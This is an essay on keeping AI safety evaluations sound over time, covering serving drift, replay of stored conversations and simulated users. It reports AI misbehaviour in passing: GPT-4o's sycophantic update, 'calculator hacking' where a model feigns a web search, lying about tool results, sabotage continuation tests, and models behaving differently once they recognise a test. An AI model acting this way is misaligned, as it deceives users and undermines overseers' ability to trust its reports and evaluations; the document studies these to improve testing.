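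A dated model name usually fixes the weights but little else about how the model is served. A backend fingerprint, such as the one OpenAI has offered, is a short code returned with each reply and meant to track some of these other details. The provider changes the code when it changes the serving set-up. If the code changes between turns 6 and 7 of a refund conversation, two set-ups produced that conversation, though the change may not have affected the model's behaviour. An unchanged code shows only that the provider recorded no change, so there may still be faults that the provider hasn't noticed.

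Providers list their current model aliases, dated versions and planned retirement dates on web pages that they revise often, so it is worth saving a copy on the day the evaluation starts.

### Three documented incidents

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Someone testing ChatGPT throughout that week would have tested the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt, all called GPT-4o.

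OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Outsiders could have noticed the change only with a test that measured flattery. OpenAI's own offline evaluations generally looked good, and none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

Three overlapping infrastructure faults at Anthropic affected Claude models in August and September 2025. None involved new weights. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ (2025), citing Anthropic's postmortem, reports that this affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. A server misconfiguration corrupted some Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 output from August 25 to 28, and some Sonnet 4 output until September 2. A compiler bug in the step that picks the most likely tokens affected Claude Haiku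 3.5 for almost two weeks.

A dated model name would not have protected an evaluation from these faults. Anthropic's internal checks missed them at first, and the company found them only after numerous user reports, according to The Decoder. In its first public notice, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) on September 9, Anthropic dated one fault to August 5. An evaluation run in early August could therefore have been affected a month before anyone outside the company could look up the reason.

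The effect on multi-turn tests depends on how the misrouted requests were distributed. If each request had an independent 16% chance of going to the wrong server, 97% of 20-turn conversations would include at least one reply from the wrong server. But according to an unofficial copy of the postmortem, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. If every follow-up went to the same server as the first message, 16% of conversations would be affected from start to finish and the rest not at all. An evaluator could easily mistake that cluster of odd conversations for a property of particular scenarios.

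**Claude Code, March and April 2026.** Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a period of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related tools.

| Change | In effect | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those left on the default setting |
| A bug deleted the model's older reasoning at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
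| A new system-prompt line limited the length of messages | April 16 to April 20 | Coding sessions with the new prompt |

Anyone who used the product could see the first change, because a notice announced it. Most automated tests would have missed the second, because they don't pause for an hour in the middle of a conversation. The harm also took several turns to develop, as the model kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The third change passed weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, which would be hard to detect from outside in four days.

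None of this affected the API, so an evaluator who tested the same models there would have missed the problems in the product.

### How much behaviour varies within one deployment

Incidents like these are unusual, but misbehaviour rates also change when nothing has gone wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) is mostly about forecasting behaviour before release, but it also reports on ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI's successive GPT-5 models. A model labelled the last reply in each conversation for many kinds of misbehaviour, and the paper compares weekly rates within one model's deployment with the change from one model to the next.

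The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median variation between adjacent deployments, so for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the week of measurement mattered more than which of two adjacent models was measured. Above the 75th percentile, variation between deployments was larger, so the largest shifts came with new models.

Williams and colleagues warn that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments during each deployment confound this comparison. Users' conversations also changed from week to week, a source of variation that a test with fixed scenarios would remove. Chance must account for some of the remaining variation. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or some 27,000 a week if evenly spread. Unsafe replies about self-harm occurred about 5 times per 100,000, or one or two times a week, and a count that small can easily double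 by chance.

Still, a safety result measured in launch week is weak evidence about the same model two months later.

### Probe prompts as an alarm

The cheapest check is to send a fixed set of prompts before, during and after the evaluation and see whether the answers change. Most prompts are poor at detecting small changes, though. At low temperature, for example, a model usually starts its answer to "What is the capital of France?" with the same word even after slight retraining.

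Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. These are the same near-ties that make temperature-0 runs diverge. If the two top tokens have logits that differ by $\delta$, and all the others are far behind, the first one's probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\delta}=\frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

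At an exact tie, $p$ is one half and the second expression equals $1/(4T)$, which grows without limit as the temperature falls toward zero. At $T=0.01$, a shift of 0.03 in the gap moves the probability from 50% to 95%. If the first token led by 1, the same shift would have no visible effect, because $p$ would stay at practically 100%.

Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by sending random one-token inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeping the ones that get more than one answer. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and sample each prompt three times at every later check. The test statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the reference and later answer frequencies. It is 0 if the frequencies match and 1 if the two sets of answers don't overlap.

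In tests on nine small open models altered by known amounts, the method scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, using hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best other method that used only output text reached 61% at that cost and 88% at $67 a year. A method that reads token probabilities did slightly better, because each reply shows the probabilities themselves instead of one random draw from them, but only some APIs return these probabilities.

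They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. One of these changes had a public explanation. The host, Together AI, had redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model twice the size. The endpoints were cheap ones, many of them open models run by third parties, so 8 in 53 is weak evidence of how often OpenAI or Anthropic change their main models.

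This method is hard to use on some of the models that evaluators most want to check. It requires a temperature near 0, which several recent Claude models don't allow, and access to the first word the model generates, which is unavailable if the provider hides the reasoning. It also doesn't show whether a change matters. In the laboratory tests it usually detected a single step of extra training, which might have no effect on how a refund agent treats customers.

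### Comparing two samples of replies

Where near-tie prompts don't work, an evaluator can compare ordinary replies with a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. For the refund agent, the evaluator might take a stored history and collect 100 next replies before the evaluation and 100 after it. The test then goes as follows:

1. Choose a measure of the difference between the two sets, such as the gap in how often the reply opens a ticket, and compute it.
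2. Pool the 200 replies, split them at random into two new sets of 100, and compute the same measure.
3. Repeat the random split 1,000 times or more.
4. Count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one.

If that happens in fewer than 5% of splits, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But an evaluator who tests every day for 20 days at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Chauvin and colleagues guard against this by requiring a change to last at least four days, but this misses short faults. An evaluator could instead use a stricter threshold for each daily test.

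When a hosted model is open, the evaluator can make a stronger comparison by running the original weights as a reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes this approach. For each prompt, a rank test scores one reply from the API against many replies from the local copy. If the two models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The test also allows for a dishonest provider that swaps in another model for only some requests, and it uses prompts that look like normal traffic so that the provider can't detect them and treat them differently.

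A strict test of this kind raises false alarms, because honest providers run the same weights on different hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts the temperature of the local copy to match the provider's replies, which accounts for most harmless differences. It then counts the replies that are still very improbable under the local model and compares that number with results from a range of legitimate set-ups. The method met its false-alarm target on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints, and needed a few hundred requests to detect a provider that replaced the model on 10% of requests. The test costs cents in API charges and takes a few minutes of GPU time.

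One of Chauvin and colleagues' checks uses 15 requests, far fewer than a few hundred. A check that small would probably have missed the Claude routing fault even in its worst hour, because only two or three of the 15 replies would have come from the wrong servers.

Outsiders cannot run the original weights of a closed model, so evaluators can only compare the API's current outputs with a sample they collected earlier. This comparison can show that the model has changed since then, but not whether the first sample came from the model the provider advertised.

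### Has the failure rate changed?

An alarm from the probes leaves open whether the model has become less safe. To answer that, the evaluator has to rerun some of the actual test and compare failure rates, which takes many more conversations than people tend to expect. To detect a change from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level), each of the two samples needs about

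$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

conversations, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this gives 435 conversations before and 435 after. For a rise from 5% to 7% it gives about 2,200. With 100 in each sample, an evaluator would miss a doubling from 5% to 10% nearly three times out of four. The formula assumes independent conversations, so repeated runs of one scenario count for less.

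*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) begins with a null test, in which the same model answers all the questions twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 model configurations, using 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. One question asks, in effect, whether the model would take more access than its task needs. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

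Kaplan uses the noise to calculate the smallest drift that the questions would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the safe answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that varied more. For a battery of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. The judge caused between 2% and 16% of the noise and the tested models' randomness caused most of the rest, so adding questions would help much more than improving the judge.

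To check that the questions could detect real drift, Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. After training on data that was 75% harmful, its rate of safe answers about self-interest was only about 1 point lower than after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A provider that lowers its default reasoning effort could therefore expose a problem already in the weights. If customers can change the effort, evaluators should test at more than one level.

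A single overall score can also hide drift. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the total score across seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18.

Kaplan created all of this drift on purpose in small models, and did not test closed models or providers' updates. There is older evidence from deployed systems. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. As Kaplan notes, they also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, which was 2.8% for one model and 7.0% for the other. Most later studies of drift did not measure this.

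The lack of a significant difference does not show that the model stayed the same. To claim that it did, the evaluator must choose an equivalence bound, the largest change that would not matter, before seeing the data. The usual rule is to claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the bound. For example, suppose the bound is 3 points and there are two samples of 435 refund conversations each. If both samples have a 5% failure rate, the interval is about ±2.4 points and the evaluator can claim equivalence. If the rates are 5% and 6%, the interval runs from −1.5 to +3.5 points and the evaluator cannot, even though the difference is far from significant.

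Kaplan used a reference bound of 5 points but did not fix it before taking the measurements, and lists this as a limitation. Bounds should be fixed first because someone who has already seen an interval of ±4 can decide that 5 points is reasonable.

### Running two models side by side

When an evaluator compares two models, outside conditions can also change between the two sets of runs. Suppose two refund agents, A and B, both fail 5% of the time. The evaluator runs A from Monday to Wednesday and B from Thursday to Saturday. On Wednesday night, the company that provides the simulated customers updates its model. The customers become more insistent, which would raise either agent's failure rate by 5 percentage points. A therefore fails about 5% of the time and B about 10%. With 435 conversations per agent, this difference has an 80% chance of being statistically significant, even though the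 agents are equally safe.

If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two agents' failure rates under the original conditions, and $\bar d_A$ and $\bar d_B$ are the average amounts that outside changes added while each was running, the expected difference in the results is

$$(m_B-m_A)+(\bar d_B-\bar d_A)$$

Unlike running more conversations, interleaving them shrinks the second term, because both agents then run under the same mix of conditions. In the example, each would score about 7.5% over the week, and the difference would be close to zero.

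The simplest way to interleave is to take one scenario at a time, start the agents' conversations within a few minutes of each other, and choose at random which agent goes first. Interleaving applies to self-hosted models too. Kaplan found that one unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, and recommends running all versions on the same server.

Interleaving has two limits. If insistent customers affect B more than A, the difference between the agents depends on the simulated user, and the result averages over two versions of that user. And if A's provider updates A on Wednesday night, A's score mixes two models. The evaluator can at least detect this update, because the gap between A and B will shift partway through the run while B's rate stays level. The probes sent during the week help date the change. The evaluator then has to analyze the conversations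 before and after it separately, and each set may be too small to support a conclusion on its own.

### After a model is retired

Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can generate new conversations with it. A script that requests the model may still run, however. After Together AI's redirect, a request for the old Mistral model would have returned fluent answers from its replacement, and an evaluator who didn't check which model had answered would have reported a failed replication of the original result.

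Some claims about the original model still hold after the model behind an API changes. A sound record of a failure still shows that the original model could fail in that way, and a failure rate still describes it on the dates of the test, with the same margin of error. If the evaluator kept the conversations, as Kaplan advises, others can score them again with a better judge and correct the rate. But nobody can find out how often the original model would have failed in new scenarios, or whether a different customer message would have prevented a particular failure.

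The old model's result also can't be used as the result for its successor. Evaluators can best compare the two by running them interleaved on the same scenarios before the old model is retired. If the old refund agent fails in 5% of those conversations and the new one in 9%, later evaluators know that a rise of about that size came with the new model. If they have only a 5% from March and a 9% from October, they can't tell whether the rise came from the model, the simulated user, the judge or something else that changed in between.

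## Replaying a stored conversation or generating a new one

An evaluator can also replay a conversation kept from a retired model by cutting it off just after a customer's message, showing the new model everything up to that point, and asking for the next reply. The alternative is regeneration, in which the evaluator goes back to the scenario and has the new model take part in a whole new conversation.

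Replay takes little compute and gives every model the same history. But that history is off-policy, which means that something other than the target model wrote or edited the assistant's turns. Regeneration avoids this problem but requires someone to play the customer again, usually another language model.

### What each procedure estimates

Write $f_X(h)$ for the probability that model $X$ fails in its next reply to history $h$, and $D_Y$ for the distribution of histories that arise when model $Y$ handles the conversations. Replaying $Y$'s conversations with $X$ estimates

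$$r(X\to Y)=\sum_h D_Y(h)\,f_X(h)$$

In new conversations, $X$ would face histories that it had helped to write, and its failure rate per reply would be $r(X\to X)$. The difference between the two is

$$r(X\to Y)-r(X\to X)=\sum_h\big[D_Y(h)-D_X(h)\big]\,f_X(h)$$

Suppose the old refund agent promised money it wasn't allowed to pay in 20% of the stored histories, while the new agent makes such promises in only 2% of its own conversations. The new agent makes an unapproved payment in its next reply 30% of the time when the history contains such a promise and 1% of the time when it doesn't. Replaying the stored histories gives a failure rate of $0.20\times0.30+0.80\times0.01$, or 6.8%. In its own conversations the new agent would fail in about 1.6% of such replies, so replay overstates the risk more than fourfold. If the two agents' promise rates were reversed, replay would understate the risk,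 reporting 1.6% when the true rate is 6.8%.

Replaying only the next reply also misses failures that take several replies. A single $90 refund breaks no rule in the refund test, so the judge can record a failure only if the stored history already contains the first $90 refund. An evaluator can continue the replay for more turns, but then a simulated user has to write the customer's new messages, as in regeneration.

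When a conversation is regenerated, the tested model writes all the assistant replies, but the history also depends on who plays the user, so the measured failure rate applies to that particular simulated user. If the stored conversations came from real customers, replaying them keeps the genuine user messages, but the earlier assistant replies aren't the tested model's own.

Evaluators often choose between the two methods based on how many model calls each needs. Regenerating a 20-turn conversation takes 20 replies from the target model and about as many messages from the simulated user, while a replay takes one reply. Replay also makes comparisons between models more precise, because both models receive the same histories and any differences between those histories affect both. But an evaluator who compares two models this way should use histories from each of them. If all the histories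 come from model A, only A is continuing from its own earlier replies. If the ranking is the same on both sets of histories, it doesn't depend on which model produced them.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has used replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The method works as follows:

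1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Generate the next reply with the new model.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
4. Have a grader model label each reply for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and use the rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

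Only one reply follows each prefix. In preliminary experiments, adding more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the graders labelled only the last reply, so this finding is weak evidence about failures that build up over several turns, such as the split refund.

The main comparison was with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

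That gap overstates replay's advantage. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, on which both the old and the new model had a failure rate of zero, so the set gave no prediction. Without those three cases, replay got 9 of 10 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Also, nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, replay got 20 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

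Replay can also forecast an actual rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or about 6.7. However, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, replay beat that assumption on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the planned statistical test found no advantage ($p=0.66$). Where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases, so it seems most useful for spotting change.

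Williams and colleagues report that they registered a first set of predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and a revised set on April 20, after improving the software but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates and a wrongly copied rate. Correcting the estimates raised the $p$-value for replay's advantage over Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer treat that result as confirmatory.

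The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Replay had predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. However, replay would have exposed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, so rarer failures need targeted tests.

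### Where the errors came from

Two things can make a replay forecast wrong. The test set-up may differ from the real product (environment fidelity), or the old model's histories may differ from the ones the new model will meet (prefix shift). Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 once these were available. If $R$ is its real rate, then

$$\frac{R}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{R}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}$$

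The first factor on the right compares a model with itself on its own histories, so it should be 1 unless something is wrong with the set-up. The second factor isolates the effect of the histories, because the model and the set-up stay the same. One factor can be above 1 and the other below 1, so that they partly cancel, which means a good forecast doesn't prove that both are close to 1.

The largest errors came mostly from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the set-up must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was sampling software that differed from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because web pages and files may have changed since the original conversation. Browser misuse would be especially sensitive to these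 changes.

Prefix shift was probably small partly because successive GPT-5 models write similar replies and attract similar users. An evaluator who replays one company's conversations with another company's model shouldn't count on a factor of 2.5. Users may also change their habits when a model gains new abilities. Williams and colleagues recommend using the most recent conversations, since misbehaviour rates change over time even while the same model is deployed.

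Any evaluator with stored conversations can run the same self-comparison. For example, before testing a new refund agent, the evaluator has the old agent reply again to its own stored histories. If 5% of the original replies broke a rule but only 2% of the new ones do, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the replay set-up is wrong. Possible causes include a missing system prompt, a different reasoning effort or a database that no longer matches the conversation.

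Another benefit of real histories is that they don't look like a test. When GPT-5.2 classified its own conversations in separate calls, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional evaluations. This matters for any safety result, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers.

### Simulating the tools

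An agent's next step may involve hundreds of tool calls. An unreleased model with live tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent, such as leaking data or deleting files. OpenAI therefore had another language model write the tool results. The test used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a discriminator model the same prefix with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A perfect simulation would win half the time. The basic simulator won 11.6% of the time. It reached 49.5% with four kinds of help:

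- the original run, so that an identical call could return an identical result
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could execute commands
- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The result is strong, but it depends on the discriminator. Both the simulator and the discriminator were GPT-5.4, with prompts tuned against each other over eight rounds, and a different discriminator might detect differences that this one missed. The original run also helps less when the new model behaves differently, and that different behaviour is often what an evaluator wants to study. Comparing misbehaviour rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex runs with simulated tools, the rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

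### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with production rates. In the main study's version of this test, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data.

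These averages hide much larger errors on some behaviours that matter for agent tests. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat is also a poor source of long histories, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. For a refund agent, a few hundred real support conversations would probably be more useful than 100,000 from WildChat.

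### When a model notices that it did not write the history

Replay can also go wrong if the target model treats borrowed replies differently from its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied two forms of this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Detection means that the model, when asked, correctly identifies text as not its own. Resistance means that it abandons the approach taken in the inserted text and returns to its usual behaviour, whether or not it comments on the text.

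When forged text is harmful, it is hard to tell whether a model has noticed the forgery or just objects to the content. The experiment therefore used harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only questions that the model answered the same way across seven wordings. The researchers then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply.

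Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched conversation. With the most effective prompt, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures, which count what the model reported when asked one way, understate its ability.

Inserting complete earlier replies is the closest match to replaying a stored conversation. With these insertions, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without flagging the insertion in 28% of cases, and flagged it but went along with it in 4%. An evaluator who only asked the model whether it had written the history would miss most of the effect. Across all the models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.08$). An unfamiliar writing style mainly increased detection, while disagreement with the content mainly increased resistance.

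In a safety test, resistance can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the stored history contains an improper promise by the old refund agent, and the new agent withdraws it. The result is sound if the new agent would also withdraw a promise of its own, but it may withdraw only promises in a style it wouldn't use. To find out which is true, the evaluator needs histories in which the new agent made the promise itself, and can collect them by regenerating conversations until there are enough.

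### Continuation tests

When misconduct is very rare, evaluators may be unable to collect such histories. They can instead run a continuation test, which gives the model a history in which the assistant has already begun to do something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging a project, and checks whether the model carries on. Wang and colleagues ran such a test and note that Kirk, Souly and colleagues later developed a similar one for *Evaluating Whether AI Models Would Sabotage AI Safety Research* (2026). Like any replay from a chosen prefix, a continuation test can't show how often a model would start the misconduct on its own.

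After each continuation, Wang and colleagues asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the misaligned histories. This may be less of a problem for continuation tests than it appears, because the model might disown any misconduct, including its own. The experiment had no false-positive control to check this. Such a control would require histories in which Opus 4.5 really had behaved this badly, and these are very hard to obtain.

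Evidence from ordinary programming tasks shows why the missing control matters. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the runs that other models had written, but it also disowned most of its own successful runs. Without the results on its own runs, it would have seemed excellent at detecting other models' work.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and only rarely, although Opus 4.6 distinguished original from replaced replies well above chance when asked directly. So the 88% figure doesn't measure how often awareness spoils continuation tests, though models could still affect the results by resisting the replaced replies without saying so.

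Some of the clues come from the test software. Wang and colleagues used Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which added markup tags to GPT-5.2's replies when it reloaded stored conversations. The tags were visible only in the raw API requests. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a sign that the text was not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned a history. An evaluator can find such artefacts by sending one conversation live, reloading it from storage, and comparing the two raw requests character by character.

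### Histories that are too good

A history that the target model didn't write can also help it. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tests function calling, which means choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs correctly. People wrote its 109 conversations, playing both the user and the agent. The benchmark cuts them at each of 506 points where the agent should call a tool and always gives the model the correct history up to that point, even if the model would have made a mistake earlier.

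Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better in longer conversations. Alkhouli and colleagues suggest that the correct earlier turns served as worked examples whose pattern the model copied. The trend is uncertain because only 25 of the test points had more than ten user turns before them. Still, the concern applies to any replay of model answers, because a high score at turn 12 shows how the model performs after 11 good turns, and the model may seldom produce 11 good turns itself.

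A model's own earlier replies can make its later answers less accurate. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 48 mathematics problems in pieces, using part of Laban and Hayashi's material. In one condition the model saw the whole conversation, and in the other it saw only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its own replies in view and 43 without them. Mistral-7B solved 3 with them and 17 without. Llama-4 Scout solved 41 with them and 46 without, a difference that could be chance. These are older and mostly small models, and the two conditions also differed in length, but the results suggest that a test can miss large drops in accuracy when it replaces a model's own replies with flawless ones.

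Stored conversations from the best human staff would therefore be a poor basis for estimating the refund agent's failures late in a conversation. The staff never made the careless promise in the first message, so the agent never has to deal with its consequences.

### How simulated users differ from people

Generating a new conversation makes the model deal with its own earlier mistakes, but it also replaces the customer with a simulated user. In customer-service tests, simulated users are usually easier to handle. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that the same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users. Of people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% when GPT-4o played the user.

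The pattern extends beyond customer service. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 fields and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while general-purpose models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102, depending on the model and prompt. These models also revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback than real users did.

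An evaluator can't correct for easy simulated customers by subtracting a few points, because the error varies from task to task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries carry out 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with a GPT-4o agent. They chose the tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. The average with US participants was fairly close, at 45.2%. But the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

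Selection explains some of this. The study sorted tasks by their results in five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has about a 33% chance of failing all five. Such a task would probably have succeeded more often in a second set of simulated runs too.

People also differ from one another, so a single simulated user can't represent everyone. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated users matched the AAVE speakers less well.

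### Changing or improving the simulated user

Changing the model that simulates the user can also change the result. In *UserProxyBench*, Seshadri and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks and measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

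A more realistic simulated user seems like a solution, and some models trained to imitate users are now very convincing. In *TRACER* (2026), judges had to pick the real conversation from a pair in which the other was simulated. They were right over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when a small model trained to imitate users did.

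A simulated user that sounds human can still bias an evaluation. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that gives one chosen agent more favourable feedback. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four sets of quality measures tested detected it. An evaluator comparing two refund agents could therefore pick the wrong one, even if the simulated customer passes every realism check.

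Prompting isn't a reliable fix either. In the Sim2Real study, giving GPT-5-mini a persona based on the study's findings about real customers made some features more human, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Models trained to imitate users also had trouble following the task instructions, and one sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

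It is more practical to measure the simulated user's effect on the results than to try to remove it. The evaluator fixes the simulated user's model, version, prompt and temperature, then repeats part of the test with a simulated user from a different model family. Suppose the refund agent fails in 5% of conversations with one simulated customer and 12% with the other. The report should give both figures, because the 8.5% average would hide the difference.

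Agreement between two simulated users is reassuring, but both may be too polite. For claims about real customers, Sim2Real recommends having people complete a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from each area, and checking whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions still hold.

### Shortened and summarised histories

Both procedures require deciding how much of the conversation the model sees. Many agents drop or summarise old messages to save space, and two evaluations of the same conversation can differ because only one of them does this.

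Şenol tested an extreme case, with 100-turn conversations in which a model had to keep track of budgets, warehouse stock and similar figures. Given the full history, three models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. In a second condition, a program replaced the history with an exact summary of the current figures, and accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%. The summary was shorter than the history, contained none of the model's earlier mistakes and was always correct, so it is unclear which of these helped. A summary written by a model would probably help less.

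Omitting one fact from a conversation summary can change the result of a safety test. An agent that has already refunded a customer $90 may pay another $90, exceeding its limit, if the summary reads "customer has a complaint about headphones" instead of "customer received $90 for broken headphones".

Reasoning models write out their thinking before each reply, but a stored conversation often contains only the replies, so an evaluator can lose the earlier reasoning without noticing. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran eight open models on multi-turn tool tasks with and without the reasoning from earlier turns, keeping all actions and results. Without that reasoning, Baichuan-M2-32B's success rate fell from 51.8% to 0.5%, Qwen3-32B's barely changed (40.3% to 40.5%), and R1-Distill-14B's rose from 0.9% to 4.9%. Model size did not predict the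 effect, so an evaluator has to test each model.

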